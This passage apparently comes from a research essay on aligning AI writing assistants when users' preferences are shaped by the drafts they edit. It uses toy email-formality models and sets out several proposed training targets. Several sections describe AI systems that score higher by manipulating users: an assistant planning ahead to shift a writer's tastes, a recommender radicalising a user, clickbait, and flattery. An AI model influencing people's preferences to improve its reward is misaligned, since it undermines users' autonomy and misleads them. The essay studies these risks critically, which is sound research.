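The simplest option is to ignore preferences and write drafts that people edit as little as possible. PRELUDE already scores assistants by edit distance, which Gao and colleagues treat as a measure of the user's effort. A developer could keep that score and drop the assumption that a latent preference drives the edits. The company can calculate the score for every email without asking questions, and a writer who only wants the report from Tom will be glad to have less to do. She also doesn't have to write anything from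 scratch, a requirement that Gröner and Chiou think would make an assistant worse to use.

Edit distance is a rough measure of effort, though. Replacing a long greeting with her usual one takes many keystrokes and no thought, while changing "when you can" to "by noon" takes few keystrokes but makes her think about how Tom will react. *MindCopilot* (2026) proposes a measure that gives more weight to changes of meaning and corrections of fact than to local rewording. This measure correlated more strongly with editing time than ordinary edit distance did.

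Less effort doesn't guarantee a better email. Gröner and Chiou describe the worry that people who start from a draft settle for an acceptable text instead of the best one. In Hazra and colleagues' experiment, reviewers favoured the abstracts that people had edited more. Effort also isn't everyone's main concern, as Baumler and colleagues found among people who preferred to write alone.

### When the writer adapts to the assistant

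Edits can also shrink because the writer changes while the assistant stays the same. In a toy model with invented numbers, the assistant drafts every email at a formality of 7. The writer's ideal is 3 at first, but editing takes effort, so she sends the midpoint between her ideal and the draft. She then gets used to what she sent, and her ideal moves halfway towards it.

| Email | Her ideal beforehand | Draft | She sends | Change in formality |
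|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4.75 | 7 | 5.875 | 1.125 |
| 4 | 5.31 | 7 | 6.16 | 0.84 |

If the gap between her ideal and the draft is g, she changes the draft by g/2. The email she sends is also g/2 above her ideal, so her ideal rises by half of that, or g/4. The next gap is 3g/4, so each edit is a quarter smaller than the last. By the tenth email she changes the formality by only 0.15, and her ideal has reached 6.7.

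The assistant has learned nothing, although a chart of these edits would look like a successful assistant's. Trying a different draft at this stage wouldn't expose the problem. If the assistant offered a 3 for the tenth email, she would raise it by 1.85 to 4.85, so the comparison would favour formal drafts, even though she would have sent the same 3 unchanged at the start. This doesn't show that her shift towards formality is bad for her, since she may have discovered that formal emails work better.

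This assistant influences her without any incentive to do so, whereas the AI system in an example from Carroll and colleagues scored higher by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. They count it as influence if a person's standards develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. Their real-world example of a system with an incentive to influence people is a recommender trained to maximise clicks over time, where each click reflects what the person wants at that moment. An assistant that minimises total edits has a similar goal, because the writer edits each draft according to the ideal she has that day.

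Suppose the assistant can now draft at a formality of either 3 or 7, but its casual drafts are clumsy. Fixing the clumsy phrases takes as much work as changing an email's formality by one point, while the formal drafts need no such repairs. Casual drafts then require 1 point of editing per email for as long as the writer uses the assistant. Formal drafts require 2 points for the first email, 1.5 for the second, and so on. Over six emails, casual drafts require less editing, at 6 points compared with about 6.6. Over seven, formal drafts require less, at about 6.9 points compared with 7. An assistant that plans at least seven emails ahead will therefore do better by changing what she wants than by giving her what she wanted at the start.

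Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified setting in which one action can permanently switch a person from one set of standards to another. If the system can get a better long-run average after the switch than it could without switching, every optimal plan over a long enough period includes the switch.

An assistant that considered only the next email would choose the casual draft, which has a penalty of 1 instead of 2. But short-term planning can encourage other kinds of influence. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a recommender shows clickbait because it gets clicks now, ignoring the trust it will lose later. A writing assistant might similarly produce confident drafts that a busy writer sends unedited and regrets sending when a colleague finds the errors. Carroll and colleagues conclude that changing how far ahead a system plans can't remove every incentive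 to influence people.

Asking the writer to judge all her emails at the end wouldn't help in the toy model. After ten emails her ideal would be about 6.8, and she would think her first email, a 5, was too casual. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to this kind of target, because people rate an AI answer after it has had a chance to persuade them. They expect such a target to leave even more room for undesirable influence than adding up satisfaction at each moment.

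Kanwal and Tran later argued that once preferences can change, the target for an AI system remains undetermined until someone makes an assumption about which preferences should count. Adding the changes to the mathematics isn't enough. For the writer, somebody has to decide whether her ideal of 3 before the first email matters more than her ideal of 6.8 after the tenth.

Developers can also influence people's answers on purpose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that changing the question people answered could bring their stated preferences closer to the preference model the researchers meant to fit. Systems trained on the answers then performed near-optimally more often with one preference model, but the change didn't produce consistently better results with another. Such influence can be useful when researchers can independently check how well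 the resulting system performs. A developer who got writers to fit a model of tone would have no comparable way to check that the tone was right.

### Letting the preference depend on the draft

A developer who accepts that drafts shape preferences could include the draft in the model of the writer's preferences. The assistant would then predict what the writer wants after she reads a particular draft, without assuming she wanted the same thing before reading it.

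Suppose she turns a draft at 2 into an email at 3, and a draft at 8 into an email at 7. A model with one fixed ideal and no other reason for her to keep parts of the draft would predict the same email both times. A draft-dependent model can predict both the 3 and the 7. It could also predict how customers' emails would change if the company made its default style more formal, or explain why hospital summaries for the same patient ended up at different lengths. The edit distribution that Misra and colleagues use already depends on the draft.

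The difficulty comes when the assistant has to choose a draft. Let t(d) be the formality she wants after reading a draft at level d, and let her satisfaction with an email at level y′ be

U(y′|d) = −(y′ − t(d))²

If t(2) = 3 and t(8) = 7, she sends the 3 after the casual draft and the 7 after the formal one. Her satisfaction is 0 both times, the highest possible, so the model gives no reason to prefer either draft.

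We could add 5 to her satisfaction with every email that starts from the formal draft. The model would still predict that she sends a 7 after that draft, because adding the same amount to every option doesn't change which one is best. But the formal draft would now seem better to offer. Adding 5 to her satisfaction after the casual draft instead would reverse the recommendation without changing any prediction about her edits. So her edits can't show which version of the model is right.

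The developer could break the tie by choosing the draft she edits least. That doesn't help in this example, because she changes each draft by one point, and in general it goes back to minimising edits. If the model also predicts that she would leave a 5 unchanged, offering a 5 would save her work but wouldn't make her more satisfied with it than with the 3 or the 7 she would otherwise have sent.

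She could also see both drafts and pick one to start from. That would give the developer more information, but the economists Bernheim and Rangel point out in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008) that choosing between choice situations is another choice situation. She might pick the casual draft when it appears first and the formal one when it appears last. The developer would then need a reason to trust one order over the other.

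The problem would remain even with more data about how drafts affect the writer. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows exactly how a person evaluates every outcome and how each action will change those evaluations. They still find situations, which they call normatively ambiguous, where no policy is best by every set of standards the person could come to have. An assistant that could predict every edit perfectly would face the same ambiguity if the writer would prefer casual drafts after a month of casual ones and formal drafts after a month of formal ones.

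### Choices that hold across drafts

Another option is to act only on preferences that hold whatever draft the writer starts from. Bernheim and Rangel developed a rule of this kind for economists who want to respect people's choices even when those choices conflict. Unlike preference purification, it doesn't involve guessing what someone would choose if they reasoned perfectly.

The rule describes each choice situation by a set of options, X, and an ancillary condition, d. An ancillary condition is anything that may affect the choice but that someone choosing on the person's behalf would ignore, such as the order of the options or a number mentioned beforehand. C(X, d) is the set of options she is willing to choose in that situation. Bernheim and Rangel then define an unambiguous choice relation, P\*:

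x P\* y if, in every situation (X, d) where x and y are both available, y is not in C(X, d)

Option x is unambiguously chosen over y if a person never chooses y when x is available. For an AI assistant, the options are finished emails and the ancillary condition is the draft. Treating the draft this way seems reasonable because Tom reads the same words whichever draft they came from.

Suppose a writer edits a casual draft on one occasion and a formal draft on another. After each, an experimenter asks her to choose from several sets of finished emails in three registers.

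| Emails on offer | Choice after a casual draft | Choice after a formal draft |
|---|---|---|
| Casual and neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| Neutral and formal | Neutral | Formal |
| Casual and formal | Casual | Formal |
| All three | Neutral | Formal |

She never chooses the casual email when the neutral one is available, so neutral P\* casual. An assistant could replace a casual email with a neutral one without going against any of her choices. But she chooses neutral over formal after one draft and formal over neutral after the other, so P\* doesn't rank those two. It doesn't rank casual and formal either. The rule excludes the casual email as her best option, but the assistant needs some other basis for choosing between neutral and formal.

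The experimenter has to offer pairs because edits alone may not be enough. A writer who is free to edit can always produce any register, so if she always sent neutral emails, we would never see her choose between casual and formal. The definition would then absurdly rank each above the other, since she never chose either. Bernheim and Rangel avoid this by requiring choices from every finite set of options.

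If the writer in the table had chosen the casual email over the neutral one after the casual draft, P\* would not rank any email above another. A writer who wants whatever register she has just read is the clearest case of a constructed preference, and P\* gives no guidance about her. It also gives none about Anna, whose edits satisfy the balance equation and favour casual emails, because she sometimes turns each kind of draft into each kind of email.

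A similar problem arises on the formality scale. Suppose a writer's ideal is 5 before she sees a draft, and the draft she sees moves her ideal two-thirds of the way towards its own formality. Drafts from 2 to 8 then give her ideals from 3 to 7. She would choose a 3 over a 2, and a 7 over an 8, after any of these drafts. But P\* can't rank any two emails between 3 and 7, because each is her favourite after some draft. If drafts moved her ideal only a sixth of the way, the unranked range would shrink to between 4.5 and 5.5. Bernheim and Rangel show that their rule approaches an ordinary preference ranking as the effect of the ancillary condition gets smaller, so the rule is most precise when the draft hardly matters.

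The rule can also be too cautious about someone with a fixed preference. Dana's ideal is always 3, but to save effort she turns a draft at 7 into a 5 and a draft at 1 into a 2. From these edits, the rule can't rank the 2 and the 5, although she prefers the 2. Asking her to choose between the two finished emails would solve this, because she would pick the 2 after either draft.

Bernheim and Rangel defend this caution by proving that any other rule that never overrules a choice makes fewer distinctions than P\*. P\* also can't rank options in a circle, such as casual above neutral, neutral above formal and formal above casual. In a later restatement, Bernheim accepts that people often construct preferences when they have to choose, and thinks economists should admit when choices don't settle what is better for someone. If the price someone puts on an object varies from $3 to $5 depending on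 how the question is asked, we can conclude only that the object is worth between $3 and $5 to them.

Bernheim allows one way to narrow the range, which is to exclude mistakes. For him, a choice is a mistake if the person misunderstood the options or their consequences and would otherwise have chosen differently. His example is an American in London who looks left and steps in front of a bus. A writer makes this kind of mistake if she overlooks a sentence giving Tom another week that she would have deleted had she noticed it. But if a formal draft makes a formal email seem right to her, she hasn't misunderstood her options or their consequences, so her choice isn't excluded and still conflicts with the one she makes after a casual draft.

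Carroll and colleagues propose a similar test for AI systems, called ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"). The system may act only in ways at least as good as doing nothing by every set of standards the person could come to have. Among these, it must not choose an option if another is better by some sets of standards and worse by none.

We can apply this test to a single email, judged only by how close its formality is to the writer's ideal. Suppose drafts can give her any ideal from 3 to 7, and with no draft she would write an 8. A 3 fails the test, because if her ideal were 7 she would prefer the 8. A 6 just passes, since it is as far from 7 as the 8 is. Anything from 6 to 8 passes, but a 7 is better than anything above it whatever her ideal, so the assistant should aim for somewhere from 6 to 7. This keeps the email close to what she would write alone, even though much of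 that comes from habit. If she would write a 5 with no draft, only another 5 would pass, and the assistant couldn't improve the email's tone. Kanwal and Tran object more generally that a rule this cautious reduces alignment to something trivial.

### People who choose alike after both drafts

Bernheim and Rangel's rule requires seeing the same person choose in several conditions. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, observe that researchers usually see each person choose only once. They show that, under certain assumptions, researchers can still work out how many people would choose the same way in either condition, and what those people prefer.

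Suppose a company randomly gives each of its writers either a casual or a formal draft of the same email. Each writer then sends either a casual or a formal text. Of those who get the casual draft, 80% send a casual text, compared with 30% of those who get the formal draft.

Goldin and Reck call a feature like the draft a frame, and make four assumptions about it:

- The frame doesn't change which option a person really prefers.
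- Which frame a person sees is unrelated to how they would choose, as random assignment ensures.
- Anyone who would choose the same option under both frames prefers that option.
- The frame never pushes anyone in the opposite direction, so nobody sends a casual text only when the draft is formal.

Under the last assumption, the 30% who send a casual text after a formal draft would also have sent one after a casual draft. Because the company assigned drafts at random, about 30% of all writers would send a casual text after either draft. Similarly, the 20% who send a formal text after a casual draft would also have sent one after a formal draft. Goldin and Reck call these two groups consistent, and together they make up 50% of writers. The other 50% send whichever kind of text they are given.

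Let Y(1) be the share who send a casual text after a casual draft, and Y(0) the share who do so after a formal draft. The share of consistent writers who prefer casual texts is

Y(0) / (Y(0) + 1 − Y(1)) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6

So 60% of the consistent writers prefer casual texts. In Goldin and Reck's own example, customers decide whether a company may use their data. If 40% allow it when they have to opt in, and 65% allow it when they have to opt out to refuse, then 75% are consistent, and about 53% of those want to allow it.

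The first assumption, that everyone has a preference the draft can't change, is hard to accept for AI drafts. If half the writers form their preference while reading the draft, they violate it. But we need only random assignment and the last assumption to calculate that 30% send a casual text whichever draft they get and 20% send a formal one. We need the other two assumptions to call these choices preferences. Goldin and Reck say that someone who thinks inconsistent people have no preference worth counting can stop at the figure for consistent people, which here is 60% casual.

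If the inconsistent writers do have preferences, we don't know what they are. The share of all writers who prefer casual texts could be anywhere from 30%, if all the inconsistent writers prefer formal texts, to 80%, if they all prefer casual ones. We could use the consistent writers' 60% for everyone if we assume that the two groups have similar preferences, but people who resist a draft may differ from those who accept it. Goldin and Reck studied default enrolment in a company pension plan and found that employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to prefer enrolment.

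Comparing similar people can reduce this problem. Suppose half the writers are new employees, of whom 90% send a casual text after a casual draft and 10% after a formal one. For experienced employees, the figures are 70% and 50%. The formula implies that 50% of consistent new employees and 62.5% of consistent experienced ones prefer casual texts. If the inconsistent writers in each group have the same preferences as the consistent ones, then 56.25% of all writers prefer casual texts. This is below the simple formula's estimate of 60%, which gives new employees too little weight because only 20% of them are consistent, compared with 80% of experienced ones.

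The company could also make the frame easier to resist without changing what writers prefer, perhaps by giving a random group more time. Suppose 75% of that group send a casual text after a casual draft and 40% do after a formal one. Then 65% are consistent, meaning they send the same style whichever draft they get. The extra 15% consists of 10% who send casual texts either way and 5% who send formal ones, so two-thirds of the newly consistent writers prefer casual texts. This method could uncover the preferences of people like Dana, who keep parts of the draft to save effort. The results would be misleading if spending more time with the draft made people like its style more.

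Some writers may also react against drafts, finding casual ones flippant and formal ones stuffy. If 10% always send the opposite style to the draft they receive, the company could still observe the same 80% and 30%. In that case, 20% of writers would send casual texts whichever draft they received, and 10% would send formal ones. Two-thirds of this consistent 30% would prefer casual texts. Goldin and Reck show that people who react against drafts always bias the formula's estimate towards one half. Without the assumption that there are no such people, the share of all writers who prefer casual texts could be anywhere from 10% to 100%.

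Even when all the assumptions hold, the 60% is a figure for a group, but a personal assistant needs to know what one writer prefers. A writer who sends a formal email after a casual draft has gone against the draft, so she must be consistent and prefer formal emails. Likewise, one who sends a casual email after a formal draft must prefer casual emails. If half the writers get each kind of draft, we can identify the preferences of a quarter of them this way. The rest keep the style they were given, and we can't tell from one email whether they wanted it. After a casual draft, 80% of writers send a casual email, made up of 30% who would have sent one after a formal draft too and 50% who would not. So a writer who keeps the casual style has only a 37.5% chance of being consistent.

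An assistant could instead treat one writer's emails as the group and choose a casual or formal draft at random for each. It might estimate that in half her emails the final tone doesn't depend on the draft, and that 60% of those are casual. That wouldn't show what she wanted in the other half. The calculation also assumes that each draft affects only the email it was written for. If her ideal drifts as it does in the toy model, a formal draft on Monday changes what she does with a casual one on Thursday. Goldin and Reck similarly warn that when people see both frames, the order can affect what they choose.

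## Targets based on the writer's judgement and purpose

When a writer keeps whichever style the assistant gives her, her choices don't show which style it should offer. Besides recording which email she kept, the assistant's designers can find out later what she thinks of it, help her work out what she wants before she chooses, or judge the email by whether it achieves its purpose.

### Asking again after a few days

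The writer's email to Tom was a 3, and the next morning she wished she had sent a 5. An assistant could collect such judgements by asking about a few of her emails some days after she sends them. If it only asked whether she was happy with an email, she might say yes to nearly all of them. It would learn more by showing her versions at 3, 5 and 7 with the same facts and asking which she would rather have sent. The company could then train on these answers instead of her edits.

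Kanwal and Tran similarly define dissatisfaction on reflection as high when a person, looking back, would prefer a readily available revision of what happened. They leave open how long to wait, and the delay could change the result. *Write the bad first draft yourself*, an online training module, describes a 2026 experiment by Lee and colleagues with 269 professionals. People who copied and pasted AI text were the most satisfied group right after the task, but the least satisfied after a later task they had to do unaided. They may have been rating the later task, so this doesn't show that they regretted the pasted text, but it is still a reason not to rely on how a writer feels when she presses send.

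Waiting doesn't remove every influence of the draft. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their preferences had been weak or uncertain. So later approval may be least reliable for the writers whose preferences the draft helped to form. As in the test to distinguish Dana from Ella, all the versions should have new wording, so that the writer doesn't pick one because she recognises it. The company still has to vary the original drafts, to check whether her later judgement just follows them.

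It also matters why she changed her mind. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses aiming for informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if she knew more. This makes sense when people change their minds because they have learned something. If Tom says he took "when you can" to mean there was no rush, the writer learns something about the phrase that she didn't know when she sent it. But preferences can also drift or adapt to a person's surroundings, as the writer's might after a month of formal drafts, and then the later preference is no better informed than the earlier one.

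An assistant could ask her what she has learned since sending the email and also check Tom's reply, although one reply is weak evidence about a phrase. She may also answer only the questions about emails that went wrong, which would make her look more dissatisfied than she is.

### When the question shapes the answer

A writer's later judgements depend on how somebody asks for them. Asking whether the email was too soft may remind her of the auditors, while asking whether it was too cold may remind her of lunch with Tom. According to query theory, even the order of the two questions could matter. Someone who rejects edits as evidence because the draft shaped them seems to have the same reason to reject later judgements, since the questions shape those.

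This objection is right that no way of asking is neutral, but the company can vary the question as well as the draft. Suppose it asks the writer to compare the 3 and the 5, sometimes after reminding her of the deadline and sometimes after reminding her that she works with Tom every week. If she picks the 5 both times, her judgement holds up whichever aim she considers. If she picks the 5 after the first reminder and the 3 after the second, she has two conflicting aims and hasn't settled how to balance them. The assistant shouldn't average these answers and write a 4. It could offer her both versions next time, or ask which aim matters more for that email.

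Even so, a writer who gives the same judgement when asked in five different ways might give a different one when asked in a sixth. The company should also decide on the questions in advance, because otherwise it could keep whichever wording gets the most approval for its drafts.

### A building code for preferences

In 1999, the decision researchers John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade argued that if people construct their values while answering a question, measuring a preference is more like architecture than archaeology. The person measuring the preference helps to shape it, and can do so well or badly, instead of uncovering one that already exists. The researchers therefore proposed a "building code", a set of guidelines for helping people avoid common faults when they construct a preference, such as taking too narrow a view of the problem, overlooking things they care about, or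 avoiding an uncomfortable trade-off. A preference that meets the code is defensible because of how the person reached it, whether or not it matches one they held before.

In their account, the right method also depends on the purpose of the measurement. A researcher who wants to predict what shoppers will buy should recreate the shop's conditions, including its distractions. One who wants to design something that serves people well should help them think. Edits that people make in a hurry may help predict which drafts they will send unchanged, but be poor evidence of which emails they would defend.

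Payne and colleagues weren't writing about AI drafts, but an assistant could apply their approach in these steps:

1. Before showing a draft, it asks what the email has to achieve. The writer says that she needs the report before the auditors arrive on Thursday and wants to stay on good terms with Tom.
2. It shows her two drafts with the same facts and clearly different tones, such as a 3 and a 7, in random order.
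3. When she picks one, it points out what she would give up. The casual draft may be friendlier, but "when you can" leaves the timing to Tom.
4. It shows her the finished email next to her aims and asks whether anything is missing.
5. For a few emails, it repeats the choice a week later with different drafts, such as a 1 and a 5.

The system would record the writer's aims and the trade-offs she accepted, as well as the email she chose. A note that she "will accept some stiffness to keep a firm deadline" might help with a later reminder to a supplier, where a score of 7 alone would not. This is plausible but would need testing.

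These steps are a lot of work for an email that takes two minutes to write, so they make more sense for a new kind of email or an important one. The steps can also influence the writer's choice. She may give too much weight to staying on good terms with Tom because she has just said she wants to. And after seeing a 3 and a 7, she may settle on a 5 because it is in the middle, like the shopper with the medium pillow. The last step can detect this. If she settles on a 3 after seeing a 1 and a 5, the pair of drafts has probably influenced her choice.

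Even a careful writer could follow every step twice and end up with a 4 one time and a 6 the other. The steps allow both results, just as a building code allows many different safe houses, and they give no reason to call either email her real preference.

### Teaching people to answer as a model expects

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* also intervenes in how people answer, but to make the answers fit an algorithm. Participants compared pairs of short paths taken by a delivery vehicle in a simple game. A system that learns from such comparisons has to assume that people follow some rule when choosing. One rule is that people add up the points the vehicle earns along each path. Another is that they consider how far each path falls short of the best possible play. People following the first rule can prefer a path that picks up a coin while heading away from the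 goal, even if they would reject it under the second.

The researchers taught each rule to a group of ten people, while a third group of ten learned only the game. Each trained group's answers fitted its rule better than the untrained group's did. In another experiment, with nine people per group, they changed only the question. They asked some people which path had better immediate outcomes and others which path reflected better decision-making, instead of asking "Which path do you prefer?" The effect was smaller and statistically reliable for only one of the two new questions.

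The researchers say they change only how people turn their values into answers, and don't try to alter the values themselves, which they call the reward function. This distinction is clear in the game because the researchers had taught everyone how to score points and could check the results against that scoring. But because participants were given the scoring, the experiments didn't test whether such training leaves people's own values untouched.

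Suppose a company trained the writer to compare emails by how quickly they would get a reply. Her answers would probably become more consistent and easier to learn from. But she might have stopped caring as much about courtesy, or she might still care and have stopped reporting it, and the company couldn't tell which from how well the model fit her answers. The building code also influences her, but it gives her a chance to notice a consideration missing from the assistant's model. Training her to fit the model would treat that consideration as an error.

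### Judging the email by its job

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether preferences should be the target. They argue that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its role. In their view, RLHF already works this way to some extent. The people who rate AI answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would personally like to receive it. Their ratings are evidence about a standard, although developers often call them preferences.

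Some standards for a reminder about a late report are fairly clear. The email should say which report is late and when the writer needs it, get the facts right and be polite to Tom. To apply these standards, a developer needs written criteria, examples that experienced colleagues consider good, and perhaps feedback from recipients about which emails they found clear. The assistant can then check each draft before the writer sees it. A draft without a deadline would fail, even if the writer would have kept it. Unlike a method that has to recover a latent preference, this check works for a writer who has no view about the email yet.

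Reducing the purpose to a single outcome, such as how soon Tom sends the report, would be a mistake, because an assistant could then do well by making him anxious, and the writer would have to deal with the consequences. Several tones may also meet all the standards. For example, the standards could rule out a grovelling 1 and an icy 10 but allow both a 3 and a 7.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer this with a standard for the assistant. They suggest that a good assistant doesn't claim to be certain about a person's preferences or assume that what she wants in one context carries over to another. When options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It respects her values and lets them change without manipulating them, and it respects other people too. So if she were choosing between a 3 and a 7, it might show her both and explain the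 difference. If she were angry and asked for an email with an invented complaint about Tom, it might try to dissuade her.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that an assistant still has to learn what each person wants, but they separate this from learning how to help her. They also accept learned scores for narrow tasks such as grocery shopping, where people readily trade one value against another. Choosing between "Hi" and "Hello" may be similar, so an assistant could learn greetings from edits and apply stricter standards to the parts of an email that commit the writer to something.

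The hardest problem is deciding who sets the standards. Agarwal and colleagues found that AI suggestions made Indian participants' writing more like American participants'. A company that enforced one country's idea of professional English would deliberately cause the same kind of shift. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the standards, but people can't negotiate over every email. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes approximating what the affected people would agree to, using methods that take less time and effort. For example, the assistant might check whether Tom would have good reason to object to an email.

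Standards also need revising. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), which builds on Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' argument, points out that preference training relies on a snapshot while users and the world keep changing. A written standard for office emails can go out of date in the same way.

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) considers the objection that companies that adopt such standards could lose out in the market, because people reward whatever pleases them in the moment. It replies that the harms of giving people what they prefer, such as more flattery from AI systems, could eventually create pressure for something better. But this seems to require that people notice the harms. For example, a writer whose reminders are always pleasant and slightly vague may blame her colleagues for being slow and not suspect the wording.

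### Better goals that people did not act on

A text can score well on quality and still fail its purpose. Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized but Unowned*, tested this with personal goals. They asked 470 US adults to write a reflection on the past year. About half then wrote their own three goals. The rest received three goals that GPT-5.2 had written from their reflections, and retyped them word for word so that both groups typed. The quality scores measured how specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound the goals were.

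| Measure | Own goals | AI-written goals |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, scored by an AI model (1 to 5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| Quality, scored by people for a sample of 90 goals (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.29 |
| Feeling that the goals are one's own (1 to 7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment to the goals (1 to 7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| "I feel that this goal reflects what I truly want" (1 to 7) | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Acted on at least two goals within two weeks | 72.8% | 46.6% |

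The last row shows what the 332 people who returned for a follow-up survey said they had done. The two groups returned at similar rates, so selective dropout probably doesn't explain the gap.

Chi and colleagues attribute much of the difference to psychological ownership, the feeling that something is one's own. Ownership ratings taken right after the writing task statistically accounted for 32% of the effect on later action. People gave these ratings before they acted, so their actions couldn't have caused the ratings. But the researchers assigned the source of people's goals and only measured ownership, so something else could have lowered both ownership and action.

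One possible explanation is that the goals didn't fit. GPT-5.2 both chose and worded the goals, and the reflection questions didn't ask about goals. Someone who wrote about a stressful year at work might have received a well-worded goal about exercise that she had no interest in. The lower scores for "what I truly want" are consistent with this. To separate ownership from fit, researchers could have everyone choose their own goals and then have an AI model reword only some people's. If the reworded goals led to less action, the loss of ownership would be a more likely cause.

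Either way, the quality score didn't measure whether the goals got people to act, which was their purpose. A developer who trained an assistant to maximise that score would have produced goals that people were less likely to act on. Ownership probably matters less for the email to Tom, which has served most of its purpose once he reads it. Chi and colleagues say that the drawbacks of low ownership in emails are mostly social. Ownership should matter more for a work plan the writer has to carry out, or for wedding vows.

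Chi and colleagues suggest asking people whether a goal feels like their own and helping them revise it if it doesn't. They also recommend starting from the person's draft and letting the AI model suggest changes. Their experiment didn't test this, but Lee and colleagues tested it on short work tasks. According to *Write the bad first draft yourself*, people who wrote a draft before using AI to refine it felt about as much ownership as people who used no AI.

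Ownership would be a poor target on its own, because people can feel strongly attached to a vague goal or a rude email. A company could also raise ownership scores without improving the text. Chi and colleagues cite research in which longer, more detailed prompts increased people's sense of ownership over AI-assisted writing, so an assistant trained to increase ownership might ask for more input than it needs. But retyping the goals left ownership low, which suggests that effort alone isn't enough.

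### Setting limits on influence

All these methods influence the writer in some way. Kanwal and Tran's proposal, which they call Constructive Alignment, makes that influence the thing to design. An AI system would still try to improve a person's well-being, but only in ways that meet five constraints:

- It should not increase conflict between her immediate wants, her goals, her sense of who she is and her values.
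- She should endorse the result on reflection.
- Her preferences should not move too far or too fast because of the system.
- The system should not make her factual beliefs less accurate where her preferences depend on them.
- When the system is uncertain about what she wants, it should keep her options open.

A draft that cited a non-existent company policy on formal emails would break the fourth constraint. If the writer believed the policy was real, she might start to prefer formal emails for a false reason.

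The third constraint is the most precise. Let θ be a person's preferences, π the way the system behaves and π₀ a baseline for comparison, such as a version that intervenes as little as possible. At each time t, the system's influence is the distance between the preferences she would be expected to have under each:

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

Kanwal and Tran set one limit on this distance at any time and another on its sum over the whole period.

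In the earlier toy model, an assistant that always drafts at a formality of 7 moves the writer's ideal from 3 to 4, then to 4.75, and then to 5.31 before her fourth email. If her ideal would have stayed at 3 under the baseline, it has now moved 2.31 away, so a limit of 2 would flag the assistant by the fourth email. The second constraint, later endorsement, might miss this case on its own, because by the end she has come to like formal emails.

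The limits don't work quite as intended, though. Kanwal and Tran present the limit on each distance as a way to control the speed of change, but a sudden jump from 3 to 5 and a slow drift from 3 to 5 both end at a distance of 2. To control speed, they would have to limit how much the distance grows from one email to the next. The writer can reach the limit on the sum through a small, lasting change, even if she is glad of it. If her ideal shifts by half a point and stays there, each email adds 0.5 to the sum, and she reaches a limit of 10 after 20 emails.

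The result also depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran say that in education the right comparison might be a human tutor. If a good colleague would have taught the writer to prefer a 5 by her fourth email, the distance falls from 2.31 to 0.31 and the assistant passes. This has the same difficulty as the blank page. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when a person's existing preferences are already moving in a harmful direction, as in addiction.

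To apply the constraints, a company would need to measure writers' preferences repeatedly over months and compare them with those of similar people under the baseline. That is a lot of work for an email tool, and Kanwal and Tran think the requirements should grow with a system's influence. An assistant that drafts all of someone's correspondence would need much more of this measurement than one that corrects greetings. The constraints only limit what the assistant may do, so it would still need an estimate of what is good for the writer to choose between a 4 and a 5. Kanwal and Tran assume that nobody can observe this good directly.

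### Widening what people can easily get

Robert Sugden, who criticised preference purification with Infante and Lecouteux, proposed in 2004 to judge economic arrangements by what people are able to obtain, without estimating what is good for them or what they prefer. Under his opportunity criterion, an arrangement that offers everything another offers and something more gives people more opportunity, whatever they turn out to want and however often they change their minds. An economist can say that a cafeteria selling fruit and cake gives Joe more opportunity than one selling only fruit, without deciding which food he truly prefers.

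For writing assistants, the criterion is which emails a person can produce without much effort. A company could measure this by timing testers as they produce emails at several levels of formality. Suppose one assistant drafts casually, so testers take ten seconds to get an email at formality level 3 and two minutes to get one at level 8. Another assistant has a slider that lets them get either in ten seconds. Without knowing anyone's preferences, the company can conclude that the slider gives writers more opportunity. It could also count a blank page as an option, for people who want to write alone.

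But the criterion can't rank assistants that each make a different email easy. If a third assistant drafts formally, so that an 8 takes ten seconds and a 3 takes two minutes, neither it nor the casual one offers everything the other does. The slider also needs a starting position, and writers in a hurry may leave it there. More options take longer to consider, and some people want fewer. A writer committed to plain English might prefer an assistant that can't produce "at your earliest convenience".

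The more serious problem is that an assistant can change what people want without taking any option away. People who wrote with Jakesch and colleagues' opinionated assistants could ignore every suggestion and type whatever they liked, but their opinions still shifted. Those assistants met the opportunity criterion. Kanwal and Tran's version of keeping options open is stricter because they want a system to consider its effect on a person's beliefs and preferences as well as on what she can do.
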